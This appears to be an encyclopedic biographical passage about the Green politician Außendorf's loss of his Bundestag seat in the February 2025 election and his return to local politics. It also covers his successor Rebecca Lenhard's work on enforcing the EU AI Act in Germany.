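The coalition broke up on 6 November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, who had finished behind Außendorf in their constituency in 2021. This brought the election forward from September to 23 February 2025.

Außendorf stood again in the Rheinisch-Bergischer Kreis and came third with 25,245 first votes, or 13.8%. He received about a fifth fewer votes than in 2021, when he won 18.0%. The CDU's Caroline Bosbach won the constituency, which her father Wolfgang had held when Außendorf first ran there in 2013. Nationally, the Greens' share of second votes fell by a similar proportion, from 14.8% to 11.6%, so four years in parliament had apparently not given Außendorf a personal advantage large enough to offset his party's losses.

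He did not win a seat through the state list either. The Greens won 85 seats, down from 118 in 2021, so a candidate who lost a constituency generally needed a higher list place than four years earlier. The new electoral law also limited the Bundestag to 630 members and abolished the additional seats that had enlarged it in 2021.

His term ended when the new Bundestag met on 25 March 2025, though an outdated March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia article still describes him as a sitting member. He returned to local politics and stood for the district council in 2025, second on the Greens' list, which would normally be high enough for a seat.

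Rebecca Lenhard, a new member from Nuremberg, succeeded Außendorf as the group's spokesperson for digital policy. She also took up the enforcement of the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly but requires each member state to decide which authorities will enforce it. The old coalition had fallen before passing a law to do this. In October 2025 Lenhard was the first signatory of a Green motion (*Drucksache 21/2349*) that called for enough staff and money for the Federal Network Agency and for an independent supervisory chamber within it.

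The new government's bill had its first reading on 20 March 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026). On 11 June, the industry association Bitkom announced in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) that the Bundestag planned to pass the bill that evening, with the Federal Network Agency as the central authority.
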